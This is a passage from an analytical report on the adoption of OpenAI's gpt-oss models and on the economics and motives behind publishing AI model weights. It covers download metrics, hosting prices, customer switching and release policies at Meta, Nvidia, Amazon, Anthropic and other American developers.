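The scores also depend on the version of the metric. In January 2026, Lambert's *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* used the median of the ten most downloaded models in each class as the target. By that method, gpt-oss-120b scored 40 at 90 days, with the same 10 million downloads that later gave it a score of 21.7. Newer models are also scored against newer targets, which are updated every quarter. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* gives the Chinese model GLM-5.3 a score of 3.39 after a week in September 2026, with 410,000 downloads. gpt-oss-120b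 had 429,000 after a week and scored 19.2.

A more serious problem is that Lambert and Brand sort models by their total number of weights. gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip, but most of the other popular models in its class need several. The second most downloaded, Mixtral 8x22B, had 6.1 million downloads by May, less than a sixth as many as gpt-oss-120b. It might be fairer to compare gpt-oss-120b with models of 10 to 50 billion weights, which a buyer with one chip could also run. The target for that class at 60 days was about 1.45 million downloads, so gpt-oss-120b, with 6.5 million, would have scored about 4.5. That is still very good, but Qwen 3.5 35B scored 8.75 in that class at the same age.

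The high RAM scores are compatible with the Chinese lead in total use because the models led in different size classes. gpt-oss-120b was by far the most popular of the large models that are fairly cheap to run, a group with little competition in 2025. Qwen led among small models, where most downloads happen, and DeepSeek led among the very largest, with 47% of downloads in the class above 250 billion weights.

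The metric does counter the criticism that people ignore American open models when a Chinese alternative is available. DeepSeek's V3.2 had about 648,000 downloads after 90 days and scored 0.59, below the target for its class. Lambert and Brand read the results as a sign that American models remain relatively popular long after release.

### Who runs it

OpenAI's launch announcement named three organisations that had tried gpt-oss early: AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI; the French telecommunications company Orange; and the data company Snowflake. They helped OpenAI learn about uses such as running the models on an organisation's own premises and fine-tuning them on specialised data. The announcement doesn't show whether any of them still relies on the models.

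Cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, made the models available immediately. It was the first time Amazon could offer its customers OpenAI models. Microsoft also prepared a version of gpt-oss-20b for Windows computers with a suitable graphics chip, which developers can install through its Foundry Local software. Hugging Face's figures may not include people who get the model this way.

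Competition among hosts has made gpt-oss-120b very cheap. In June 2026 one company on OpenRouter charged $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens, about a third of the median price at launch. At that price, the model suits large, routine jobs, such as sorting documents or extracting names from them, where low cost matters more than the best possible answer. But hosts don't publish what their customers use it for.

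In October 2025 the American start-up EdgeRunner AI described a version of gpt-oss-20b that it had fine-tuned for military use on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The company builds assistants for soldiers who have no internet connection and therefore cannot use a model through an API. In the company's own tests, the model matched or beat GPT-5 on most sets of military questions. These tests give little indication of how many soldiers have used it.

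### Research and chip testing

Open-weight models appeal to researchers partly because their internal calculations can be examined. Hugging Face's autumn review of the latest papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three main machine-learning conferences, found that papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The figure covers all open-weight models, and gpt-oss's share is unclear. Safety researchers have used gpt-oss, for example in the red-teaming contest, and OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard on it.

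Chip companies use gpt-oss-120b to compare hardware, because a fair comparison requires everyone to run the same model and they can't do that with a closed one. The research firm SemiAnalysis includes gpt-oss-120b in InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how quickly and efficiently different systems serve AI requests.

OpenAI used this benchmark in August 2026 to test Jalapeño, the first chip it has designed for itself. OpenAI reported that, when running gpt-oss-120b, the chip processed 1.9 times as many tokens per unit of power as Nvidia's GB200 at peak output, and completed a request in 1.03 seconds, compared with 1.80 seconds for the GB200. Engineers then had an AI system rewrite parts of the code that runs gpt-oss on the chip, and those parts ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the versions human experts had written.

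SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that answers to a set of mathematics problems were as accurate when produced on the chip as on Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied all the figures, and SemiAnalysis had not run its full set of tests. OpenAI also ran two Chinese open models, R1 and Kimi K2.5, so its engineers needed more than gpt-oss to make a convincing comparison.

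An old model can stay useful in chip benchmarks because engineers want to compare new chips with earlier results. Its presence in benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that anyone still chooses it for its answers.

### A ransomware prototype

PromptLock, the best-known harmful program built on gpt-oss, turned out to be an experiment. The security company ESET announced its discovery in August 2025, three weeks after gpt-oss was released, and called it the first known ransomware powered by AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write parts of the attack while the program was running.

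ESET had seen no sign of it in real attacks and suspected that it was unfinished. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it to study the threat, and that ESET had found a copy they uploaded to a public malware-scanning service during testing. The case confirms that someone can build gpt-oss into malicious software, but not that criminals have done so. Criminals who run the model privately would be hard to detect.

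### Has the use lasted?

gpt-oss was clearly still in use in May 2026, when gpt-oss-120b was gaining downloads faster than in its first months. Fifteen companies were still selling access to gpt-oss-120b in November, so it probably still had paying customers, since hosts have little reason to keep a model without them.

But attention has since moved to other models. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which is close in size to gpt-oss-20b. It received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, a record for the site, according to Phoenix. Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* found that small models still dominated practical use, and singled out Qwen and Google's Gemma for running on local machines.

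American developers have new alternatives as well. Phoenix lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with 2.44 million downloads by the end of November, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, with 1.25 million. Inkling 2 Mini gained likes faster than any earlier Western model. Both download totals are well below the 4.6 million that gpt-oss-120b had in a single month in the spring, but the newer models have had little time to accumulate downloads, and developers starting a project now have good reasons to prefer them.

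Companies that already run gpt-oss may keep it for years. Replacing a model means testing every task again, and a program that sorts invoices correctly doesn't need a better model. Developers will most likely stop choosing gpt-oss for new projects before they gradually replace it in existing ones. Download counts will be a poor measure of this decline, because automated systems can keep fetching a model long after most people have stopped using it, as they probably do with GPT-2. Token counts from the companies that host gpt-oss would show it much sooner.

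## What does a company gain and lose by publishing weights?

In late November 2026, OpenRouter listed 20 companies selling access to gpt-oss-120b, and the Apache licence does not require any of them to pay OpenAI. A developer that publishes weights has to make its money from other sources. Publishing pays if the extra profit it brings from those sources, now and in later years, exceeds the profit the developer gives up on the model.

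### What the developer gives up

The most obvious loss is API revenue. Only the developer of a closed model and its chosen partners can sell access to it, so they can charge well above the cost of computing. Customers could buy GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, while 16 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*). The developer of an open-weight model can still host it but no longer controls the price. Hosts on OpenRouter charge from $0.15 to $0.95 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b. A company that depends on API income could lose much of it, while a chip maker that never planned to sell access loses almost nothing.

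Publishing weights also helps competitors, who can study them, fine-tune them and sell the result. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) assumes that the profit a developer loses through openness grows exponentially as the gap to the best model shrinks, because a leading model could have earned more behind an API.

A company can't recall published weights, so an old open-weight model stays available and competes with its successors. The company also can't open a model when demand is weak and close it again when demand recovers.

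Liability is the hardest cost to estimate. Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties and limits what users can recover from the developer, but someone injured by a user's misuse of the model never agreed to that licence. People could also sue the developer of a closed model, but that developer can cut off a harmful customer.

### What it can earn instead

Companies usually profit from a free model by selling a complementary product, one that people buy more of when the model is free. When people use more AI, chip makers sell more chips and cloud companies rent out more computing. Alibaba charges businesses to run its Qwen models on its cloud. Meta earns its money from advertising, and its chief executive said in 2024 that selling access to models "isn't our business model" (quoted in Jamison and Yu).

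The complementary product has to bring in a lot of money. If publishing costs a company $40 million a year in API profit, and its cloud business keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $200 million a year in extra cloud sales to break even. The product also has to be something competitors can't easily supply. Shao and Graylin (2026) argue in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that open models make money because most users would rather pay for a managed service than look after their own chips and security. But two of the companies they say collect those payments, Groq and Fireworks, host models that others trained.

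Outsiders may also improve the model for free. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries that compress and adapt published models. One of them, LM Studio's community account, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models released between August 2024 and August 2025. The developer can learn from this work when it trains its next model, but so can its rivals.

Jamison and Yu tried to measure how much that learning is worth. They collected data on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, scoring each model's openness and counting how many developers built on it each month. Having 100 more of these developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the quality of the next model. The immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate cost, so they conclude that companies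 publish mainly for the long-term benefits.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The link between outside developers and later quality was estimated from 62 pairs of models and is only weakly significant. A company that is improving quickly might also attract more developers without learning anything from them. The larger problem is that Jamison and Yu set the cost of openness so that their model matches what companies did, then assume that future improvement makes up the shortfall. If a company published weights to please a government or hurt a rival, the calculation would count that motive as expected learning.

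Developers who get used to a model are another asset. A business that builds on one learns its weaknesses and writes its prompts and tests around them, and much of that knowledge is useless with a different model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, work out how this affects a developer that sets a licence fee and a level of openness, knowing that a rival will arrive later. Openness makes the model easier to adapt now, but it also makes switching to the rival easier. The best strategy depends on how much customers learn that is specific to the model:

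- If they learn little, they will leave anyway, so the developer opens fully and charges a high fee while it can.
- If they learn a moderate amount, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder.
- If they learn a great deal, it lowers the fee and opens up more, because experience with the model will keep them.

This theory fits a company like Alibaba better than it fits gpt-oss. Xu and colleagues assume that the developer can collect its fee no matter how open the model is. But under a permissive licence, customers can run the same weights on a cheaper host and keep everything they have learned.

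OpenAI's other likely gains, such as recruitment and political goodwill, have no market price. A developer gains from customers who can't send their data out only if it can sell them something besides the free download, such as technical support or a closed model for their less sensitive work.

### What it costs a customer to run the model

A customer can run an open-weight model on a rented chip, buy access from a host, or pay for a closed model instead. The cost of using a rented chip is:

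cost per million tokens = hourly chip cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use) × 1,000,000

A chip that rents for $3 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at $0.83 per million. If the customer has work for it only 10% of the time, the rent stays the same and the cost rises to $8.33 per million.

A thousand tokens a second is a reasonable assumption. The costs in SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* imply that an Nvidia B200 chip generates roughly 700 to 2,500 output tokens a second with gpt-oss-120b, depending on how fast each user needs the answer. In that test, the model also processed eight input tokens for each output token.

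API sellers charge for both input and output, so the comparison below uses the same mix of the two. A chip rented for 30 days costs $2,160 and can generate up to 2.6 billion output tokens. The gpt-oss price comes from the host that handles the most traffic for the model on OpenRouter, and the other prices come from OpenAI's price list.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 1 million output and 8 million input tokens | Monthly output at which a rented chip costs the same | Share of the chip's capacity |
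|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b from a host | $0.05 / $0.25 | $0.65 | 3.3 billion | 128% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.30 | 1.7 billion | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $26 | 83 million | 3.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $130 | 17 million | 0.6% |

On these assumptions, renting a chip can never be cheaper than paying the host's price, even if the customer keeps the chip busy day and night. Renting is cheaper than Luna only if the chip is in use almost two-thirds of the time, which is difficult for an office that closes in the evening. It is easily cheaper than Sol and Astra, but those models are far more capable than gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison matters only for work that gpt-oss can do well enough.

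The host is cheaper because it serves many customers, which keeps its chips busy, and because it may pay less for the chips. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 an hour for a very large cloud company. At that rate, the mix in the table costs between $0.19 and $0.68 per million output tokens. Hosts also compete on speed. One that charges $0.35 for input and $0.75 for output still handles 10.6% of the model's tokens on OpenRouter, probably because it generates 822 tokens a second for each user.

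Rent is only part of the cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a study of AI in software security, points out that open weights replace API fees with the cost of computing, engineering, maintenance and evaluation. It also warns that a cheaper model can cost more overall if people have to check more bad answers. If the system takes up $10,000 worth of an engineer's time each month, the break-even point against Sol rises from 83 million to 468 million output tokens. Against Luna, a fully used chip saves about $1,210 a month, so the customer would need nine such chips to pay for the engineer's time.

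Most of the possible saving therefore comes from replacing an expensive closed model with a cheap open one, and customers can get that saving without owning or renting chips. Customers usually need another reason to run the model themselves, such as keeping data on site, so the sales a developer loses by publishing weights will go mostly to hosts.

### Giving away the weaker model

A company can limit its losses by publishing a model that is useful but clearly worse than the one it sells. In the economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, customers who will pay little for quality move to a cheap open alternative when one appears, and those who will pay more stay with the premium product. A developer that publishes its own weaker model gives up revenue from the customers who paid least but may keep them within its ecosystem.

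Giving away one model while selling a better one stops working if paying customers no longer notice the difference. gpt-oss-120b was nearly as good as o4-mini and much cheaper, so anyone using o4-mini for routine text had good reason to switch. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's customers a new reason to keep paying. Because outsiders can improve the free model, the company has to keep improving its paid ones. Even then, the company can't win back customers whose work the free model already does well enough.

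A company loses less by publishing weights when its model is no better than one already published, because customers who would leave for a free model can already do so. Jamison and Yu find a related pattern in adoption. Among weaker models, more openness went with more adoption, but this link weakened as quality rose and turned negative above a quality score of about 0.43. The best model in their data scored 0.575. They suggest that the strongest open models need too much hardware for most people to run or adapt.

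### Do free models force prices down?

Altman's 2022 email shows that OpenAI hoped a free model would discourage rivals. A free model can put pressure on rivals' prices, but it puts the same pressure on the publisher's own prices.

OpenAI itself is the best recent example. On 30 July 2026, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6 Luna, it cut the model's price by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20% and kept the price of its top model, Sol, unchanged until a promotion in August. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to greater efficiency. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. By mid-August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground*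 (2026) described American companies fighting to keep customers who were switching to those models.

Both explanations are probably true. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI says that rewriting its low-level code reduced the cost of serving its models by 20%. There may have been other savings, but efficiency alone doesn't explain why the cheapest model, which had the closest free substitutes, got by far the largest price cut. Shao and Graylin cite figures showing that, even after the cut, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60% less per task than Luna and was almost as good.

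Broader price data give some support to the same idea. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the lowest price for a given level of performance fell slightly faster across open and closed models together than across open models alone. Mid-quality closed models suddenly became cheaper, while open ones did not. Better technology alone should have made open models cheaper too, so the study suggests that competition played a part.

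Customers get much of the benefit of published weights. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best closed and open models roughly halved over its sample. In its model, this narrowing doubles the rate at which free alternatives erode the value of closed models. Businesses that build on AI gain the equivalent of 18% to 49% of annual customer spending on closed models, depending on how the study converts the benefit into money.

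### How many customers switch?

Nagle and Yue studied traffic on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and combined it with benchmark scores. Open models cost 84% less than closed ones, weighted by use, and scored about 90% as well on GPQA. The average time for an open model to match the best closed model on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later. Yet open models accounted for about 20% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue.

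To estimate what this cost customers, Nagle and Yue looked for cases where people used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They calculated that if all of those customers had switched, they would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter for 2025. Nagle and Yue then scaled this up to the whole market, where their preferred estimate of the savings is $24.8 billion, or about 70% of all spending.

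The $24.8 billion is best read as what customers pay for things that benchmarks don't measure. OpenRouter handled less than 1% of the market, and its customers are unusually willing to try new models. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, the figure doesn't subtract the cost of switching. A company that would have to rewrite its prompts, test the results and get approval from its lawyers may be right to keep paying more for its current model.

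*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of equal measured intelligence, but their share of tokens never reached 30%. More than half of firms used only one model in any given month. Most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work, so they seem to have been trying out alternatives more than relying on them.

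Demirer and colleagues also estimated that when one host of a model cut its price by 1%, its traffic rose by slightly more than 1%. At that rate, a host that cuts its price handles more traffic for almost the same revenue.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, examined whether customers switch from closed to open models. Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products and followed them for 27 weeks, up to February 2026. Lisk estimated that a 10% price increase for one open product would raise use of another open product by about 1.3%, but use of a closed one by less than 0.1%. Customers were about 15 times as responsive within the open and closed groups as between them. Because Lisk divided the products only into these two groups, a division between cheap and expensive models could look like one between open and closed.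 Lisk also had to assume how much demand lay outside OpenRouter.

The 2025 studies were right about how slowly customers moved at the time, but customers have switched much more since then, so the studies are a poor guide to the market now. Quartz (2026) reports that American companies sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week from early February to early July, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. In *The Substitution Wave in AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) names Coinbase and the coding company Cursor among the businesses replacing closed models with open ones, and finds that they spend the savings on more tokens. In a later snapshot from Tunguz, open models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified.

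### Why closed models keep most of the revenue

Open models could become the most used and still bring in less revenue than closed models, because they are cheaper. If they have 20% of the tokens and cost 84% less, they earn about 4% of the revenue, which is what Nagle and Yue found. With 69% of the tokens and the same price gap, they would still earn only about 26%. The 4% figure may be out of date, since Mozilla repeated it in July 2026 alongside a much higher estimate of usage, about a third.

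Closed models also do more of the difficult work that customers will pay for. Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 67.9% for the best open model. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people chose much weaker ones for translation and role-play. A bad answer that wastes an hour of a programmer's time costs far more than the tokens. Business Standard (2026) reports that the five models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in June 2026 were all open, but that open models did not lead in the number of requests. Token counts may therefore exaggerate how many separate jobs customers give open models.

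In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle's explanations for why large companies choose closed models include poor information about open ones and a desire for contractual assurances and someone to hold liable. A company that hosts an open model can offer some of this protection, but it didn't train the model and may know little about how it will fail. IWB Blog's *Proprietary vs Open AI Models* (2026) suggests that many companies are still at an early stage of adopting AI. These companies will probably start with the best model available and look for savings once they have a large, predictable workload.

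Besides access to their models, closed developers sell applications, connections to office software and tools that coordinate agents. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that open models mainly threaten the model itself rather than these other products. OpenAI can cut Luna's price by 80% and still earn money from ChatGPT subscriptions. A company that sells only model access has less protection, and its profits could shrink before it has built anything else to sell.

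## What have other American developers chosen, and why?

Most large American developers now do roughly what OpenAI did with gpt-oss: they publish one model and keep a better one closed. The exceptions are Anthropic, which has not published the weights of any of its Claude models, and Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes nearly everything it makes.

| Developer | What it mainly sells | What it has published | What it keeps closed | Main reason it gives for its policy |
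|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Llama, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder | A few companies should not control AI |
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | Its chip software, CUDA | Open models speed up innovation and give users control |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, Gemini | Gemma | Gemini | Developers should have wide access to AI |
| Amazon | Retail, cloud computing | Ergo | Nova, its earlier models | Customers want control and an American supplier |
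| Microsoft | Software, cloud computing | Phi | MAI models | Open weights support American leadership |
| xAI | Subscriptions and API access | Grok-1, Grok 2.5 | Its leading Grok models | AI should be open to the public |
| Anthropic | API access and subscriptions | No Claude weights | Every Claude model | Powerful models are dangerous without safeguards |
| Ai2 | Almost nothing; it lives on grants and donations | OLMo, with training data and code | Very little | Scientists need to inspect and reproduce models |
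| Reflection AI | Models and services for businesses and government | Beam | Most training data and methods | Customers can own AI only if it is open |

Companies' public positions are a poor guide to these differences. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* lists Google with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as backers of open source, and OpenAI with Anthropic as companies that want AI restricted. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, groups Google with OpenAI and Anthropic because all three generally keep their best models closed. Both descriptions of Google are accurate, since it gives away Gemma and sells Gemini. Yet OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights.

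### Meta's changes of course

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed commercial use. A year later it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and came close to the best closed models of the time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta's apps run on Apple's phones under Apple's rules, and he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He expected that if Llama became the standard, outsiders would build tools for it that Meta could use. He also argued that openness was safer, since more people could inspect the models, and that secrecy would not stop a hostile state from stealing the weights.

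Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That summer Meta hired Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, to lead a new laboratory, and spent heavily on staffing it. At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to cut back on open releases. By the end of the year, Interconnects noted, Meta no longer updated or supported Llama. Its next major model, Muse Spark, was closed.

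Meta changed its policy again on 10 August 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, a group of models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. It also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In an essay, Zuckerberg now described the concentration of AI in a few companies as the danger, and wanted to "distribute" superintelligence instead of centralising it.

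Meta kept the promise on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active, that can run at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. PyTorch's headline, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), confirms that this is the model Meta had promised. Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Wang cited security and performance as reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

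Zuckerberg's two positions on risk don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2025 memo was about superintelligence and Muse Spark Open is well short of that. But Meta became more cautious in public after Llama fell behind and the company began an expensive attempt to catch up. It became enthusiastic again when, as Nolan suggests, it needed to regain momentum, reassure investors and distinguish itself from OpenAI and Anthropic. Openness also gave Meta a political argument for government support. Meta's competitive position explains both changes better than its view of the danger, which could explain only one of them.

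Meta's business has also changed since 2024, when Zuckerberg said that selling access to models was not how the company made money. Meta now offers developers its own API and a coding product, Muse Code, so it has more to lose from publishing its best model than it did when it released Llama 3.1.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported that the model met the thresholds in Meta's safety framework. It published detailed results in a model card but said the full evaluation report would come later. By then, Meta would be unable to recall the weights. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board is to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. This could become a real check on the company, but the October announcement doesn't mention the board.

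### Chip and cloud companies

Nvidia has the simplest commercial reason to give models away, since it sells most of the chips that run them. It also has a defensive reason, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are among Nvidia's big customers, but both want to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips. Businesses that download open models are unlikely to design chips for them, so they could replace some of the sales Nvidia loses.

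Nvidia therefore doesn't need Nemotron to be the best or even the most popular model. In Amazon's tests in late 2026, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4.1% of one set of software tasks and none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Yet Nemotron ranked sixth on OpenRouter in early October, the highest of any American open model, while gpt-oss ranked 19th (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Nvidia also gains when people run Chinese models on its chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed a ban on those models.

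Nvidia's model releases match its stated support for openness unusually well. It publishes much of Nemotron's training data and many of its training methods along with the weights, which few companies of any size do. But its CUDA software is proprietary and makes it hard for customers to switch to another company's chips. Nvidia also invests in closed developers. In July 2026 it put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence, the secretive company that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, which strengthened its ties with a long-term customer.

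Google sells computing as well, but it also has a leading closed model to protect. It introduced Gemma in February 2024, using research and technology from Gemini, and has kept most Gemma models small enough for a laptop or phone. Customers who need Gemini's full ability can't get it from Gemma, so Google risks few of its more valuable sales. Early versions of Gemma came with Google's own list of forbidden uses, but Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which fits its aim of giving developers wider access.

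Microsoft similarly publishes its small Phi models under a permissive licence and keeps its newer MAI models closed. It designed some of the MAI models for particular jobs, such as transcription. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it profits from sales of closed models it didn't build.

A cloud company can support open weights without releasing any itself. Meta's weights are available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can charge customers for the computing. This helps explain why Microsoft and Google could sign a letter praising open weights while keeping their own best models closed. It is less clear why Amazon, which already rented out computing for other developers' open models, paid to develop one.

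### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon's earlier Nova models were closed and attracted little attention. By late 2026 the company had gone a year without releasing a new one, and executive Peter DeSantis admitted that customers had been asking awkward questions. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a coding and agent model with 1.1 trillion weights, 55 billion of them active.

Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, told Fried (2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*) that the market lacked a capable open-weight model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". Amazon already hosts Chinese models, but some customers are uneasy about using them, and the government might restrict them. Amazon can offer those customers Ergo, its open-weight model, with or without such restrictions. Fried points out that Amazon can give the model away and still earn money from running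 it, and that designing its models and chips together can make its cloud an attractive place to run Ergo. Amazon has a great deal of computing to sell. It forecasts capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, according to *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026).

Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on AI SWE, a set of software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. The last column below is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

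| Model | AI SWE: tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 65.4% | $1.41 | $2.16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6% | $1.58 | $2.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.3% | About $14 | About $17 |

The cost for Opus is based on Amazon's statement that Ergo did the work at a tenth of the cost and about 3.5 times as fast, as reported in The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). On 100 such tasks, a company would save about $1,270 by choosing Ergo over Opus, but Ergo would fail about 20 more of them. The saving disappears if each extra failure costs more than about $64 to find and fix, and that amount pays for little of a software engineer's time. Ergo is therefore better suited to work that a computer can check than to work that an engineer has to review.

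The comparison with Kimi is less clear than it looks in the table. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests, but Kimi won eight of the nine public ones, including DeepSWE (77.9 to 74.2) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (63.3 to 46.2). Amazon considers the private tests the most objective because no developer could have trained on them. That is a good argument, and Moonshot may well have tuned Kimi to public benchmarks. But Amazon also chose the private tasks, which come from the kind of work it knows best. An outside tester with its own unpublished tasks could settle the matter.

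Ergo clearly leads other American open-weight models in coding. Meta's Muse Spark Open solved 28.1% of the AI SWE tasks and Reflection's Beam solved 26.4%. Meta had held the title of most capable American open-weight model for less than seven weeks before Ergo overtook it. The best closed models remain well ahead on longer work. On Amazon's "Ultra Long Horizon" test, Ergo scored 20.5, Opus 5.5 scored 60.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

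Amazon advertises Ergo as "fully" open-weight, and anyone may download, modify and redistribute it for free, subject to a usage policy. But a company that wants to sell access to it needs a separate agreement with Amazon if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12-month period. This requirement covers the large hosts that could compete with Amazon on price, a protection that OpenAI does not have for gpt-oss.

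### What the licences protect

The conditions in these licences are often better evidence of a company's interests than its essays are. Amazon sells computing, and its licence restricts large hosts. Meta runs social networks, and its Llama 2 licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission, which affected almost nobody except a few of Meta's biggest rivals. Meta has written a new licence for Muse Spark Open with what it calls "limited commercial terms", under which many developers can use the model for free.

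Elon Musk's company xAI forbids people to use Grok 2.5 to train other large models, except fine-tuned versions of Grok. The timing of its releases also suggests caution about competitors. It published Grok-1 in March 2024, weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning openness, when keeping all its own models closed would have been awkward. It published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. xAI has mainly published models that had little commercial value left, though Musk may sincerely believe in openness.

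### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. They argue against publishing the weights of a powerful model because Anthropic would then lose its means of preventing misuse. When the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened its defences against theft of the weights because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Publishing the weights would create the same risk that those defences are meant to reduce.

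Closed weights also suit Anthropic's business. The company sells API access and subscriptions, and has no advertising, chip or cloud business that would benefit from a free Claude. In a July 2025 interview, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open source a "red herring" in competition between AI companies, arguing that customers care whether a model is good and that somebody still has to run it.

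Critics say the safety argument for closed release serves commercial interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would favour it. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Both had interests or loyalties of their own, since LeCun worked for a competitor and Sacks served in an administration that was promoting open models.

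The accusation is too strong in one respect. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants safety tests for open and closed models alike, including Anthropic's. Official concern about dangerous AI has also hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security, effectively forced its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market. If Anthropic only wanted to burden its rivals, it would have reason to regret encouraging that concern. But testing rules could still burden open-weight developers more, since closed developers can rely on monitoring and account checks to pass the tests.

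Anthropic's older models are a better test of its motives. Its earliest Claude models are far weaker than models anyone can now download, so publishing them would add almost no danger. The same may be true of fairly recent models. On Amazon's AI SWE test, Claude Opus 4.8, from the previous generation, solved 40.8% of the tasks, well below both Ergo and Kimi. A coding score doesn't measure whether a model is safe to publish, and Opus 4.8 might be better than Kimi at something more dangerous. Safety is a sufficient reason to keep Anthropic's newest models closed, but it can hardly explain why the company hasn't published the weights of its first models, which it has promised to preserve. It is more plausible that Anthropic wants to hide design choices it still uses, or that it sees nothing to gain from publishing them.

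### Developers built on openness

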